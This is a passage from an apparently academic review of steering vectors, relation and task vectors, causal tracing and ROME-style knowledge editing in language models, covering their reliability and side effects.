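Most injection experiments on written-out reasoning try to change how a model reasons, not which relation it applies. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes vectors for behaviors such as backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning), expressing uncertainty and testing examples. The vectors were extracted from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the corresponding behavior more common, and subtracting the vector made the behavior less common. The researchers call this a reliable way to control reasoning.

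These vectors can still work after a model is trained further. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector extracted from a base model triggered backtracking in the version finetuned for reasoning. The vector doesn't directly raise the scores of words such as "Wait", and vectors from later layers, which do, steer less well. So the effective vector seems to trigger some process that leads to backtracking, much as function vectors trigger a lookup.

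However, steering a habit with a vector doesn't show that the vector is the model's only representation of it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a direction for confidence with one for commitment to an answer. Both change the probability that the model backtracks after proposing an answer, even though they are almost at right angles (average cosine similarity 0.028). The transfer is asymmetric, so the confidence direction's effect on backtracking doesn't mean that the commitment direction works equally well on confidence.

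Steering a habit such as backtracking is easier than steering a relation. A backtracking vector succeeds if the model reconsiders more often, regardless of where it does so or what it writes next. Suppose we want a model to use "largest city of" in place of "capital of" in the second step of the Dallas question. The model has to keep Texas as the result of the first step, write "Houston" instead of "Austin", and then return to normal for the next step. A vector that made it write "Houston" everywhere would fail, as would one that also changed "state containing" in the first step.

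Backtracking could undo an injected relation. In the confidence study, when models proposed an answer partway through their reasoning, a word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half the time. A model that has just written "Houston" might reconsider and return to "Austin". An operator could suppress backtracking while injecting the relation, but this might also stop the model from correcting its own mistakes.

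### Steering the operation in a step

The closest work to relation vectors in long reasoning is *AlgoTrace*, by Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025). They studied operations such as finding a city's nearest neighbour when planning a route. They collected written solutions to route-planning, logic, mathematics and graph problems, and sorted the tokens' hidden states from layer 17 of the model Phi-4 into 50 clusters. Another language model then labelled each cluster from samples of the text around its tokens.

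They used Todd and colleagues' method to turn a cluster into a vector, averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens in 100 solutions. They then injected the vector while the model wrote a new solution and checked the text for signs of the intended operation. They report that injection brings it out, that vectors can steer behaviour across tasks, and that adding and subtracting vectors works to some extent, particularly in a version of Phi-4 trained for reasoning.

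"Nearest neighbour of" resembles a relation because it maps one city to another. But the test measures whether the model uses the operation more often, which is closer to steering a general tendency. A test of control over the relation would also have to check that the model applies it at the intended step and names the right city. The answer also comes from distances given in the problem, whereas "capital of" usually requires a memorised fact.

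Vectors meant to improve reasoning as a whole have had smaller effects. *CoT Vectors* (2025) extracts them from written-out solutions and reports average gains of 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points in two models. These gains are for the layer that performed best when the researchers compared results across layers. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was below that of the unmodified model. The researchers found that hidden states in the middle layers depend too much on the particular problem to provide one vector for the whole task. Even if a relation has a stable vector in short prompts, that vector may be harder to extract from a long solution, where the surrounding reasoning keeps changing.

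Position is a related difficulty. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that effective function vectors form mainly at the colon just before an answer, not throughout the prompt. The researchers replicated this in Qwen3 models, but in Gemma 3 they couldn't get function vectors to work without examples. A list of word pairs has a colon before every answer, but ordinary reasoning might apply "capital of" in the middle of a sentence. An operator would have to predict where to inject the vector, because injecting it at every token could affect steps that use other relations.

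No published experiment seems to have injected a vector for an ordinary relation, such as "capital of" or "antonym of", into one step of a long chain of reasoning and tracked its effect through to the final answer. A basic test could ask the model to find a state, then its capital, then the river that runs through that city. We would inject the vector for "largest city of" only at the second step. The injection would succeed if the model still wrote "Texas", then "Houston", and then named a river in Houston. If it wrote "Houston" but then named the river in Austin, the vector would have changed the written step without controlling the reasoning.

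## Does knowing where a fact is stored make it possible to edit it cleanly?

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, so it affects every later prompt, whereas an injected vector affects the model only while it is being added. A typical edit is also narrower. It changes one fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, while a vector for "capital of" should work for any country. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The edit replaces the object and should leave everything else unchanged.

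If a model stores each fact in a particular place, finding that place should show where to edit the fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point at which a model recalls a fact and then tried to rewrite the fact there.

### Causal tracing

To find where the model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, Meng and colleagues run it three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown":

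1. In the clean run, they record every hidden state. The model answers "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state *h*, at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of *h* is how much of the probability of "Seattle" it restores. The same measure is used to rank heads for function vectors, but that method hides the relation by scrambling the examples, whereas causal tracing hides the subject with noise. Causal tracing therefore gives more information about where the model retrieves facts about the Space Needle than about where it handles "located in".

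The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

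### Rewriting one fact

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one of these blocks as a memory. The block's neurons produce a list of numbers *k*, called the key, and its second matrix *W* turns the key into the output *Wk*, called the value. ROME changes *W* so that the key for the Space Needle gives a value that leads to "Paris". It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and average the neurons' outputs at the last token of the name. This gives the key *k*\*.
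2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer when the block outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as a tower.
3. Replace *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Λ is a column and (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), which is *v*\*, as intended. The matrix *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily ordinary keys use each direction. Its inverse shifts the change towards directions that other keys seldom use.

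For example, let keys and values have two numbers each, and let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. Let *k*\* = (1, 1) and *v*\* = (1, 3), and let *C* have 4 and 1 on its diagonal because ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily. Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* = (0.25, 1) and Λ = (0, 1.6), so the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6). It maps *k*\* to (1, 3). The output for the key (1, 0), in the more used direction, changes by 0.4 to (1, 0.4). The output for the key (0, 1), in the less used direction, changes by 1.6 to (0, 2.6). Without *C*, both outputs would have changed by 1.

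An edit therefore alters the output for every other key that isn't at right angles to *C*⁻¹*k*\*. The key also represents only the subject, since the relation enters through *v*\*, so the block gives its new output whenever the model reads "Space Needle", whether the question is about the tower's city, height or architect. Only the penalty in the second step protects the other facts about the tower.

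Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements. After editing, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 99.9% of the statements tested and 99.1% of rewordings. For similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks after one was edited to be in Paris, the true answer was still more probable 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer installed the new facts equally well, but the true answer was more probable for only 10.3% of similar subjects. These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so the model might still write something else.

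ROME edits also work in only one direction. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model might still name the Space Needle when asked for the iconic landmark in Seattle, because it stores the two directions of the fact separately.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, much as tracing had suggested. However, they compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They applied ROME at each of nine layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose:

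rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, the rewrite score is about 0.90. If tracing shows where to edit, the score at a layer should be higher for facts with a strong tracing effect there. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

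These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. The 94.7% may mostly reflect how much worse the last layer is. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on rewordings and similar subjects, and when they used another model and dataset or other editing methods.

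They also made the editing task more like tracing by erasing facts, strengthening them, or forcing the model to give the right answer when noise hid the subject. Tracing helped most in the last case, but it explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success.

Many facts seem to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. These edits may still work because the residual stream is a sum, so an edit at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add later. ROME's search for *v*\* favours this because it scores each candidate by the model's final answer, after all the later layers have run. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store any fact.

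Tracing measures which hidden states carry the information in a normal run, while an edit succeeds if it overrides that information, wherever the edit is made. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited layer. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME does work better there on average. Some later work skips tracing altogether. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of an editing library.

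### The case for a different kind of localisation

If an edit only overrides a fact, the original may still be in the model and come out when the question changes. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and argued that it comes from locating the wrong components. They agreed with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. In their view, methods that look for a large effect on the output tend to find components that extract a fact and format it as an answer, whereas they wanted to find the earlier components that look the fact up.

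They used three open models of seven to nine billion parameters and a list of 1,567 athletes in three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden state, and chose the feed-forward blocks in the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those blocks to make the model associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing.

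Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy exceeded that of the other methods by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly deleted facts when the edits targeted components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when they targeted the lookup layers. After the edits guided by tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

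This is good evidence that some kinds of localisation help, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for all athletes in a model, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could pick the best layer for a particular fact. Knowing roughly where a model looks up facts may be useful even if locating each fact separately isn't. The advantage was also smaller in a broader task that turned every athlete in one sport into a golfer, where most choices of component worked about equally well.

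### What should follow from an edit

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its answers should also change to put the tower in France and French speakers in the surrounding streets. Meng and colleagues give a similar example on their project page. After an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's answer to a question about travelling there from Berlin also treats the tower as being in Rome. But a few examples aren't enough to establish how often an edit carries over to related answers.

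Early evaluations mostly checked the edited statement, its rewordings and some unrelated facts. Two 2023 benchmarks, RippleEdits (Cohen et al.) and MQuAKE (Zhong et al.), went further. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they test whether a local change spreads to related facts and to questions that need several steps.

ROME's design gives reasons to expect trouble with both. Editing the Space Needle's city may not remove a separately memorised link between the tower and the United States, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If a question only describes the tower, as "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair", the model may identify the Space Needle too late for the key to reach the edited layer.

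### Realistic tests and repeated edits

High scores on the edited statement itself have also overstated how well editing works. Many evaluations used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct answer as input and checks whether it predicts each token from the ones before it. If the new answer is "New York City", the model gets credit for predicting "City" after "New York", even if its own answer would have started with "Boston". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method tested did worse when the model had to generate the answer itself, and the weaker methods lost the most.

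In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) had the edited models answer freely in every test and used another language model to judge the answers. They also applied edits one after another to the same model, as someone keeping a model up to date would. The table gives some of their results for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. "Consequences" includes other names for the subject, reversed relations and causal implications.

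| Method | Edited fact: one edit | Edited fact: many edits | Unrelated facts: one edit | Unrelated facts: many edits | Consequences: one edit | Consequences: many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 36% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit (a later method in ROME's family) | 43% | 46% | 13.5% | 8% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
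| GRACE (external memory) | 31% | 38% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| SCR (retrieves new facts as text) | 85% | 90% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 41.9% | 45.3% |

The scores for unrelated facts apparently measure the share of correct answers, although Ren and colleagues define them as agreement with the unedited model. By that definition, the unedited model would score 100%, but it scores 15.5%. After many AlphaEdit edits, the model scored 8%, about half its original score, while a single ROME edit left it with about a fifth.

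AlphaEdit is the only method in the table that changes the model's weights and still works after many edits. After a full series of edits with AlphaEdit, the standard Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, but got the consequences right only 8.6% of the time. AlphaEdit did much worse when an edit concerned an event with several linked facts. GRACE leaves unrelated facts untouched, but models edited with it answered only 3% of reworded questions correctly. SCR does best by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the relevant new facts in the prompt, which makes each answer slower.

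Ren and colleagues also tested the edited models' reasoning, mainly in mathematics. ROME lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points after ten edits and to nearly zero after 100. AlphaEdit caused very little damage even after 100 edits, an exception to the paper's claim that editing weights consistently damages core abilities. In reasoning models, an edit could make the next word correct, but the model's written reasoning then often went back to the old fact.

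Their explanation for the damage is that hidden states barely vary in some directions. The relative change in a direction is

*R* = (size of the edit's effect in that direction) / (usual variation in that direction)

An effect of 0.1 is 1% of the usual variation where that variation is 10, but ten times the usual variation where it is 0.01. These effects can add up over repeated edits. For ROME and MEMIT, editing scores were much worse when *R* was larger. But both *R* and the damage would grow with the number of edits anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. Later layers might also ignore directions that normally carry almost no signal. Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis that others should try to falsify.

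The usual tests can also miss the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) applied 1,000 successive edits in five combinations of model and method, using the published settings. In three of the five, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing. Yet the score for the edited facts stayed at 100%, and the test on unrelated facts showed no problem. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, scores for unrelated facts did collapse, possibly because their models had to write out the answers.

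Anand also reports a less visible effect. He gave models a passage that contradicted a fact they had learned, and measured how strongly they favored their own answer over the passage's. The strength of this preference normally varies from fact to fact. After 1,000 edits by a cautious form of fine-tuning, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model had the same MMLU score as before to four decimal places, but its preferences varied 36% less across unedited facts. Anand interprets this as a loss of the ability to judge which documents to believe. The result comes from a single-author preprint and needs replication, but it illustrates how much the choice of side-effect test can matter.

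Editing the same subject more than once creates another problem, because the key in ROME depends only on the subject and each key can have only one value. A second edit to the Space Needle, perhaps to its height, must either include the first change in its new value or overwrite that change. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits of this kind and proposes a method called RoSE. In one example, researchers edited a fact about Imo State, in Nigeria, so that the answer should be Merthyr Tydfil, in Wales. When they phrased the question as an instruction, the model edited with an earlier method output "Poland", while the model edited with RoSE gave the edited answer. The paper reports better stability than the earlier method, but over only 5 to 40 successive edits.

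### Editing the relation itself

Controlling a whole relation, such as "located in", through the weights would require editing it for every subject at once. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) adapts both of Meng and colleagues' steps for this purpose, tracing the words that express the relation and then applying a rank-one update in the fifth feed-forward layer.

With the relation as the key, the update should take effect for any subject. But it still stores only one value, so it adds roughly the same vector for the Space Needle as for the Colosseum. The update is in effect a permanent injection of that vector, triggered by the words for the relation. It might switch the model from one task to another, but it can't supply a new answer for each subject. Switching off relation-specific neurons doesn't supply new answers either.

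Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe recall as a function applied to an input, which suggests a cleaner way to separate the relation from the subject. In "The capital of France is", the early hidden states at "France" are the input, those at "capital" are the function, and the later states at the last token are the result. They identified these states in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, using a form of causal tracing that adds noise to the subject, the relation or both.

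Wang and Xu tested whether the subject and relation parts work independently by replacing the states from one prompt with average states from another. For example, replacing "capital" with "currency" should change the answer for France from "Paris" to "euro". Across six relations and two wordings, the model gave the expected answer for 92% to 97% of subject swaps, 92% to 95% of relation swaps, and 89% to 93% of double swaps. For capitals in one wording, the single swaps worked 97.1% and 93.6% of the time. If the two swaps failed independently, double swaps would work 90.9% of the time, very close to the measured 91.1%.

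These numbers support the idea that the two parts can be combined, but the test is easier than it sounds. Wang and Xu define the relation's states as those in layers 0 to 10 at the relation's own tokens. Replacing all of them, starting from the first layer, is almost the same as typing a different word, so the model ought to answer the new question. The score of at least 99% for swapping the result is even less surprising, because those states include the one from which the model produces its answer. The test also used the same wording for both prompts and only facts the model could already recall. Wang and Xu's layer-by-layer swaps are more informative because they show that the relation's own tokens matter mainly in the early to middle layers, so an intervention there has to come before the information moves elsewhere.

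Wang and Xu then used the same idea to edit facts without changing the weights. When a prompt stated a false fact such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then asked for the capital, the model preferred the new answer only 14% to 19% of the time, depending on the wording. Replacing the hidden state just before "Berlin", which still represented "Paris", with an average state for the new answer raised this to 66% to 69%. They take the remaining failures, about a third of the edits, as a sign that rewriting the state doesn't capture all of the original knowledge.

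## What happens to other tasks when a vector is injected?

While an injected vector is active, it can disturb tasks that don't involve the relation, because all tasks share the same residual stream. Unlike repeated weight edits, the injection does no lasting damage to the model.

### Overlap and strength

For example, with invented numbers, let hidden states have two numbers, and suppose the model translates into French when its hidden state *h* extends far enough along the direction *w* = (0.6, 0.8). The antonym vector is *v* = (1, 0). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. If *h* = (1, 2), then *w*·*h* = 2.2, and injecting the antonym vector at strength α changes this to

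*w*·(*h* + α*v*) = 2.2 + 0.6α

Suppose the model starts translating into French when the product exceeds 3. At α = 1 the product is 2.8 and the model doesn't translate, but at α = 2 it is 3.4 and the model answers in French. A side effect can therefore appear suddenly as the strength rises, so finding none at one strength doesn't rule them out at a higher one.

The vectors that Fu and colleagues extracted from pictures indicate how much real relation vectors overlap. In Qwen3-VL, "above" has a cosine similarity of 0.56 with "right of" and 0.01 with "below". If the vectors are equally long, injecting "above" moves the hidden state 56% as far along the "right of" direction as injecting "right of" would. Under the same assumption, injecting "above" in OpenFlamingo moves the hidden state 94% as far along the "below" direction as injecting "below" would. We can't turn these percentages into error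 rates, because they compare the injected vectors only with each other, and the later layers may read a relation from a different direction.

An injected vector at right angles to the hidden state can still impair other tasks if it is long enough. Each layer rescales the hidden state to a roughly fixed length before using it. Suppose the state has length 10 and the injected vector has length 2 before it is multiplied by α. At α = 1 their sum has length 10.2, so rescaling shrinks the original content by 2%. At α = 5 the sum has length 14.1 and the original content shrinks by 29%, which weakens the signal for every other task. A very strong injection may also produce hidden states unlike any that occurred in training, and their effect on later layers is hard to predict.

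### A table that would test independence

One could test whether relations are independent by injecting each relation's vector during every relation's task, and then during unrelated benchmarks. The accuracies below are invented.

| Injected vector | Antonyms | Capitals | English to French | Arithmetic | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Antonym | 88% | 89% | 50% | 59% | 69% |
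| Capital | 79% | 95% | 74% | 60% | 52% |
| English to French | 77% | 88% | 86% | 58% | 69% |

In this example, the antonym vector lowers accuracy on translation by 25 points, but the translation vector lowers accuracy on antonyms by only 3. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted the difference. The capital vector would look harmless if we tested only the three relations, but it lowers accuracy on reading comprehension by 18 points. The average drop across the four tasks it wasn't made for is only 5 points.

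The prompts for such a test should contain worked examples or clear instructions. The model usually gets bare queries wrong, so an injection can't lower its accuracy on them much. The table should also include a row for a random vector of the same length, to separate damage caused by overlap from damage that any injection of that size would cause.

It is hard to decide what counts as damage. If we inject the antonym vector into a prompt that asks for a capital, and the model gives an antonym, the vector has arguably worked as intended. Hendel and colleagues treated this override as a success. It becomes a side effect when the operator wanted antonyms in one place but left the vector on elsewhere, or added it to a query that didn't need it. The table shows results for those cases.

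Neither Kang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report such a table for their relation vectors. Christ and colleagues made one for linear maps. Liu and colleagues made one for switching off neurons, and found that switching off one relation's neurons sometimes made the model worse at another relation. Siu, Crispino and colleagues published a similar table, described below, for behaviours such as bias.

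### Evidence from task vectors

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) report the closest measurements for relation vectors in *ELICIT*. They built a library of vectors for 20 benchmark tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or answering science questions. These tasks are broader than "capital of", but the vectors, taken from prompts with 16 worked examples, are task vectors θ like those of Hendel and colleagues.

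The system normally injects a vector only if it suits the query. In one experiment with Mistral 7B, it was made to inject the best-matching vectors for every query, apparently from a library that contained only vectors for mathematics.

| Type of question | No injection | Vectors forced on every query |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 28.8% | 15.7% |
| Knowledge | 58.8% | 47.8% |
| Reasoning | 27.4% | 31.4% |
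| Bias and ethics | 42.2% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics | 4.0% | 18.3% |

Accuracy on language understanding fell by almost half. If the vectors were all for mathematics, the gain on bias and ethics is odd, since a vector for solving equations shouldn't help a model judge what is fair. The answer format could be part of the explanation. The mathematics questions are all multiple choice, as are many of the reasoning and bias questions, whereas the language questions require words such as "True" or "positive". A vector that makes the model answer with a letter would help on multiple-choice questions and hurt on the language ones. But three of the four knowledge tests also require letters, and knowledge scores fell by 11 points, so the vectors must do some other damage too.

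Wang and colleagues also varied the injection strength. Stronger injections improved average accuracy on the 20 tasks but made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. They found this trade-off in all four models they tested, and chose to add 2θ as a good compromise. This is a large injection because θ is an entire hidden state, not a difference between two. If θ is about as long as the state it is added to, the injection is twice as long as that state. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that strong injections shift activity from the model's ordinary text prediction towards the parts used for in-context learning.

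Evidence about a vector's own task is more reassuring. Nadaf reports that average accuracy with injection fell below the zero-shot level in at most 1% of cases. However, his figures are best-case, so they would not show settings that did harm, and a vector can improve performance on its own task while reducing it on others.

### Evidence from behavioural vectors

Most measurements of side effects concern vectors for behaviours, such as honesty or the topic a model writes about. Researchers often build these vectors by the mean-difference recipe, and the risks of overlap and excessive strength apply to them too. But behaviour vectors usually act on every token of a long answer, whereas a relation vector might act on only one, so their side effects may differ in size.

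*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, bring a given concept into their answers, using up to 500 concepts. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the user's request, and its fluency. The study also tested the models' knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and bias.

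The table shows changes in the three scores for the smaller model, with each method at the strength that gave the best combined score. The prompts were in English or in four other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish), and the vectors came from the same training data in both cases.

| Method | Concept, English | Relevance, English | Fluency, English | Relevance, other languages | Fluency, other languages |
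|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions in the prompt | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Mean-difference vector | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.61 | −0.58 |
| Trained vector (SSV) | +0.71 | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, with strength set for each token (A-PSR) | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.58 | −0.05 |

Answers inevitably lose some relevance when a model has to work in an unrelated concept, and even instructions cause a small loss. But the mean-difference vector reduced relevance more than twice as much as the instructions did, while producing a third of the effect. In other languages, the loss from the vector more than doubled although the model still expressed the concept about as well, so an operator who checked only the intended effect would have missed this.

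Side effects generally grew with strength in both models. When Yang and colleagues averaged the losses over eleven measures, any activation method that had a stronger effect than instructions also caused more side effects. In the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points with an average loss of 0.12, where 1 is a measure's full range. The average weights all eleven measures equally, so someone who cares only about arithmetic could rank the methods differently.

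Weak injections sometimes improved scores on tasks they didn't target. Reversing the vector eliminated these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and didn't come from simply disturbing the model. This fits the overlap explanation, in which a vector can either improve or impair another ability.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at changes in behaviours they hadn't targeted. They applied five methods to three models with two to eight billion parameters. Some of the methods remove a direction from the hidden state, so the results aren't all about injection. After each intervention they tested the model on 18 datasets and summarised the changes on the untargeted ones as

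entanglement = √(mean of (score after − score before)²)

If one score rises by 0.10 and another falls by 0.10, the entanglement is 0.10 although the average change is zero, because the measure counts the size of each change, whether the score got better or worse.

Injected vectors changed reasoning least, by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour they targeted. Social behaviours (such as uncritical agreement with the user) and moral and political judgments changed most, by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other two models. Vectors meant to reduce false statements shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Some interventions weakened the models' safeguards as a side effect.

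The result for reasoning is encouraging, but the researchers had already discarded settings that changed ordinary output too much, which probably removed the ones most likely to damage reasoning. Most of the tests also used short multiple-choice questions, which don't show whether injecting a vector would disrupt a long chain of reasoning.

A vector's side effects depend on how it is built as well as what it is for. Of two methods aimed at unsupported claims in Llama, one made answers that contradict a supplied text rarer and the other made them more common. Siu and colleagues found that side effects were fairly consistent across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, so testing a small model may help predict side effects in a larger one from the same family.

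A behavioural vector's effect can also depend on features of the prompt that researchers tried to balance out. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) extracted their vectors from examples in which the desired answer was labelled A as often as B. Even so, in many datasets the strength of the effect depended on whether the desired answer was A or B. Researchers compiling a table of side effects should therefore vary such details of the prompt as well as the task.

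### Several vectors at once

How much two injected vectors interfere with each other also depends on their overlap. If both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of *c*, adding them moves the hidden state by 1 + *c* along each vector's direction. With *c* = 0.6 each effect is 60% too strong, and with *c* = −0.6 it is 60% too weak. An operator could correct for this by adjusting the vectors' strengths, but only if the model's response is linear.

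*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports an early experiment on steering several behaviours. When the researchers merged several vectors into one, only myopia (a preference for short-term rewards) changed substantially in the desired direction. When they injected the vectors separately, at different places in the model, myopia and wealth-seeking changed substantially and reliably, but the effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were small and less reliable. The researchers think separate injections worked better because they disturb each vector's pattern less.

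*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that others have reported success adding vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. But it also cites work that found the steering directions for the Big Five personality traits to be geometrically dependent. Each trait's vector would then carry some of the others, so an operator couldn't set the traits independently.

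Most experiments on adding relation vectors tested one task at a time. Davidson and colleagues compared adding two vectors for the same task with doubling one vector. Doubling matched the pair less often when the prompts differed in kind from those the vectors came from, which is some evidence that the two vectors complement each other. These experiments don't show whether a model could apply "antonym" to one word and "capital of" to another while both vectors are active.

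### Injecting only when a condition is met

If a vector harms only the queries it wasn't made for, the obvious remedy is to withhold it from those queries. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to compare each query with the prompts behind the stored vectors, and injected a vector only if the match was good enough. With a library of mathematics vectors, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 2.6% to 21.3% and left its accuracy on other types of question roughly unchanged. The system chose an average of 9.8 vectors for each mathematics query and almost none for other queries.

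The classifier takes about 0.1 seconds per query. In Pythia 6.9B, this raised the total time from 0.065 to 0.172 seconds, still little more than half the 0.317 seconds needed to process 16 worked examples. The classifier has to learn from data which vector matches a query, because comparing the query's embedding with the stored vectors was far less accurate.

Good matching doesn't remove all the losses. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on five tasks missing from the library rose from 39.9% to 45.6%, but its accuracy at judging whether sentences make sense fell from 72.0% to 63.4%. When the prompt already contained 16 relevant examples, adding vectors lowered average accuracy on the original 20 tasks from 55.8% to 53.1% in Llama and from 55.5% to 53.5% in Mistral. Two smaller models improved, perhaps because they learn less from examples. Operators of capable models might do better to skip injection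 if the prompt already makes the task clear.

Siu and colleagues tested a simpler condition, injecting the vector only if the prompt's hidden state was similar enough to a reference vector. Compared with steering without a safeguard, this reduced side effects and kept the intended effect about the same, except for bias. Prompts about bias were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so the intervention often ran when it shouldn't have.

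A condition based on the whole prompt also can't separate the steps within it. The question about Dallas involves both "state containing" and "capital of", so a condition that detects questions about capitals would switch the vector on for both steps.

### Limiting the change elsewhere

Another remedy is to reject injections that change ordinary answers too much. For each layer and strength, Siu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions with and without steering, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

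KL = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

They discarded settings whose average divergence exceeded 0.1. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, with original probabilities *P* and new probabilities *Q*. Using natural logarithms, lowering the likelier token's probability from 90% to 72% gives a divergence of 0.098, so the setting passes, but lowering it to 70% gives 0.116, so the setting fails.

Removing this filter strengthened the intended effect for two of the three kinds of behaviour, but often more than doubled the side effects. The filter checks only the next token, so it could miss a change that builds up over a paragraph, and an average over everyday instructions could hide serious damage to a rarer task.

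Training a vector could limit its side effects. Yang and colleagues found that trained interventions generally had a better balance of effect and side effects than vectors extracted without training. In English tests of their smaller model, the mean-difference vector gained 0.60 points of concept expression for each point of relevance and fluency lost, compared with 0.79 for the trained vector SSV, 3.2 for training a small addition to the model's weights (LoRA), and 7.7 for instructions.

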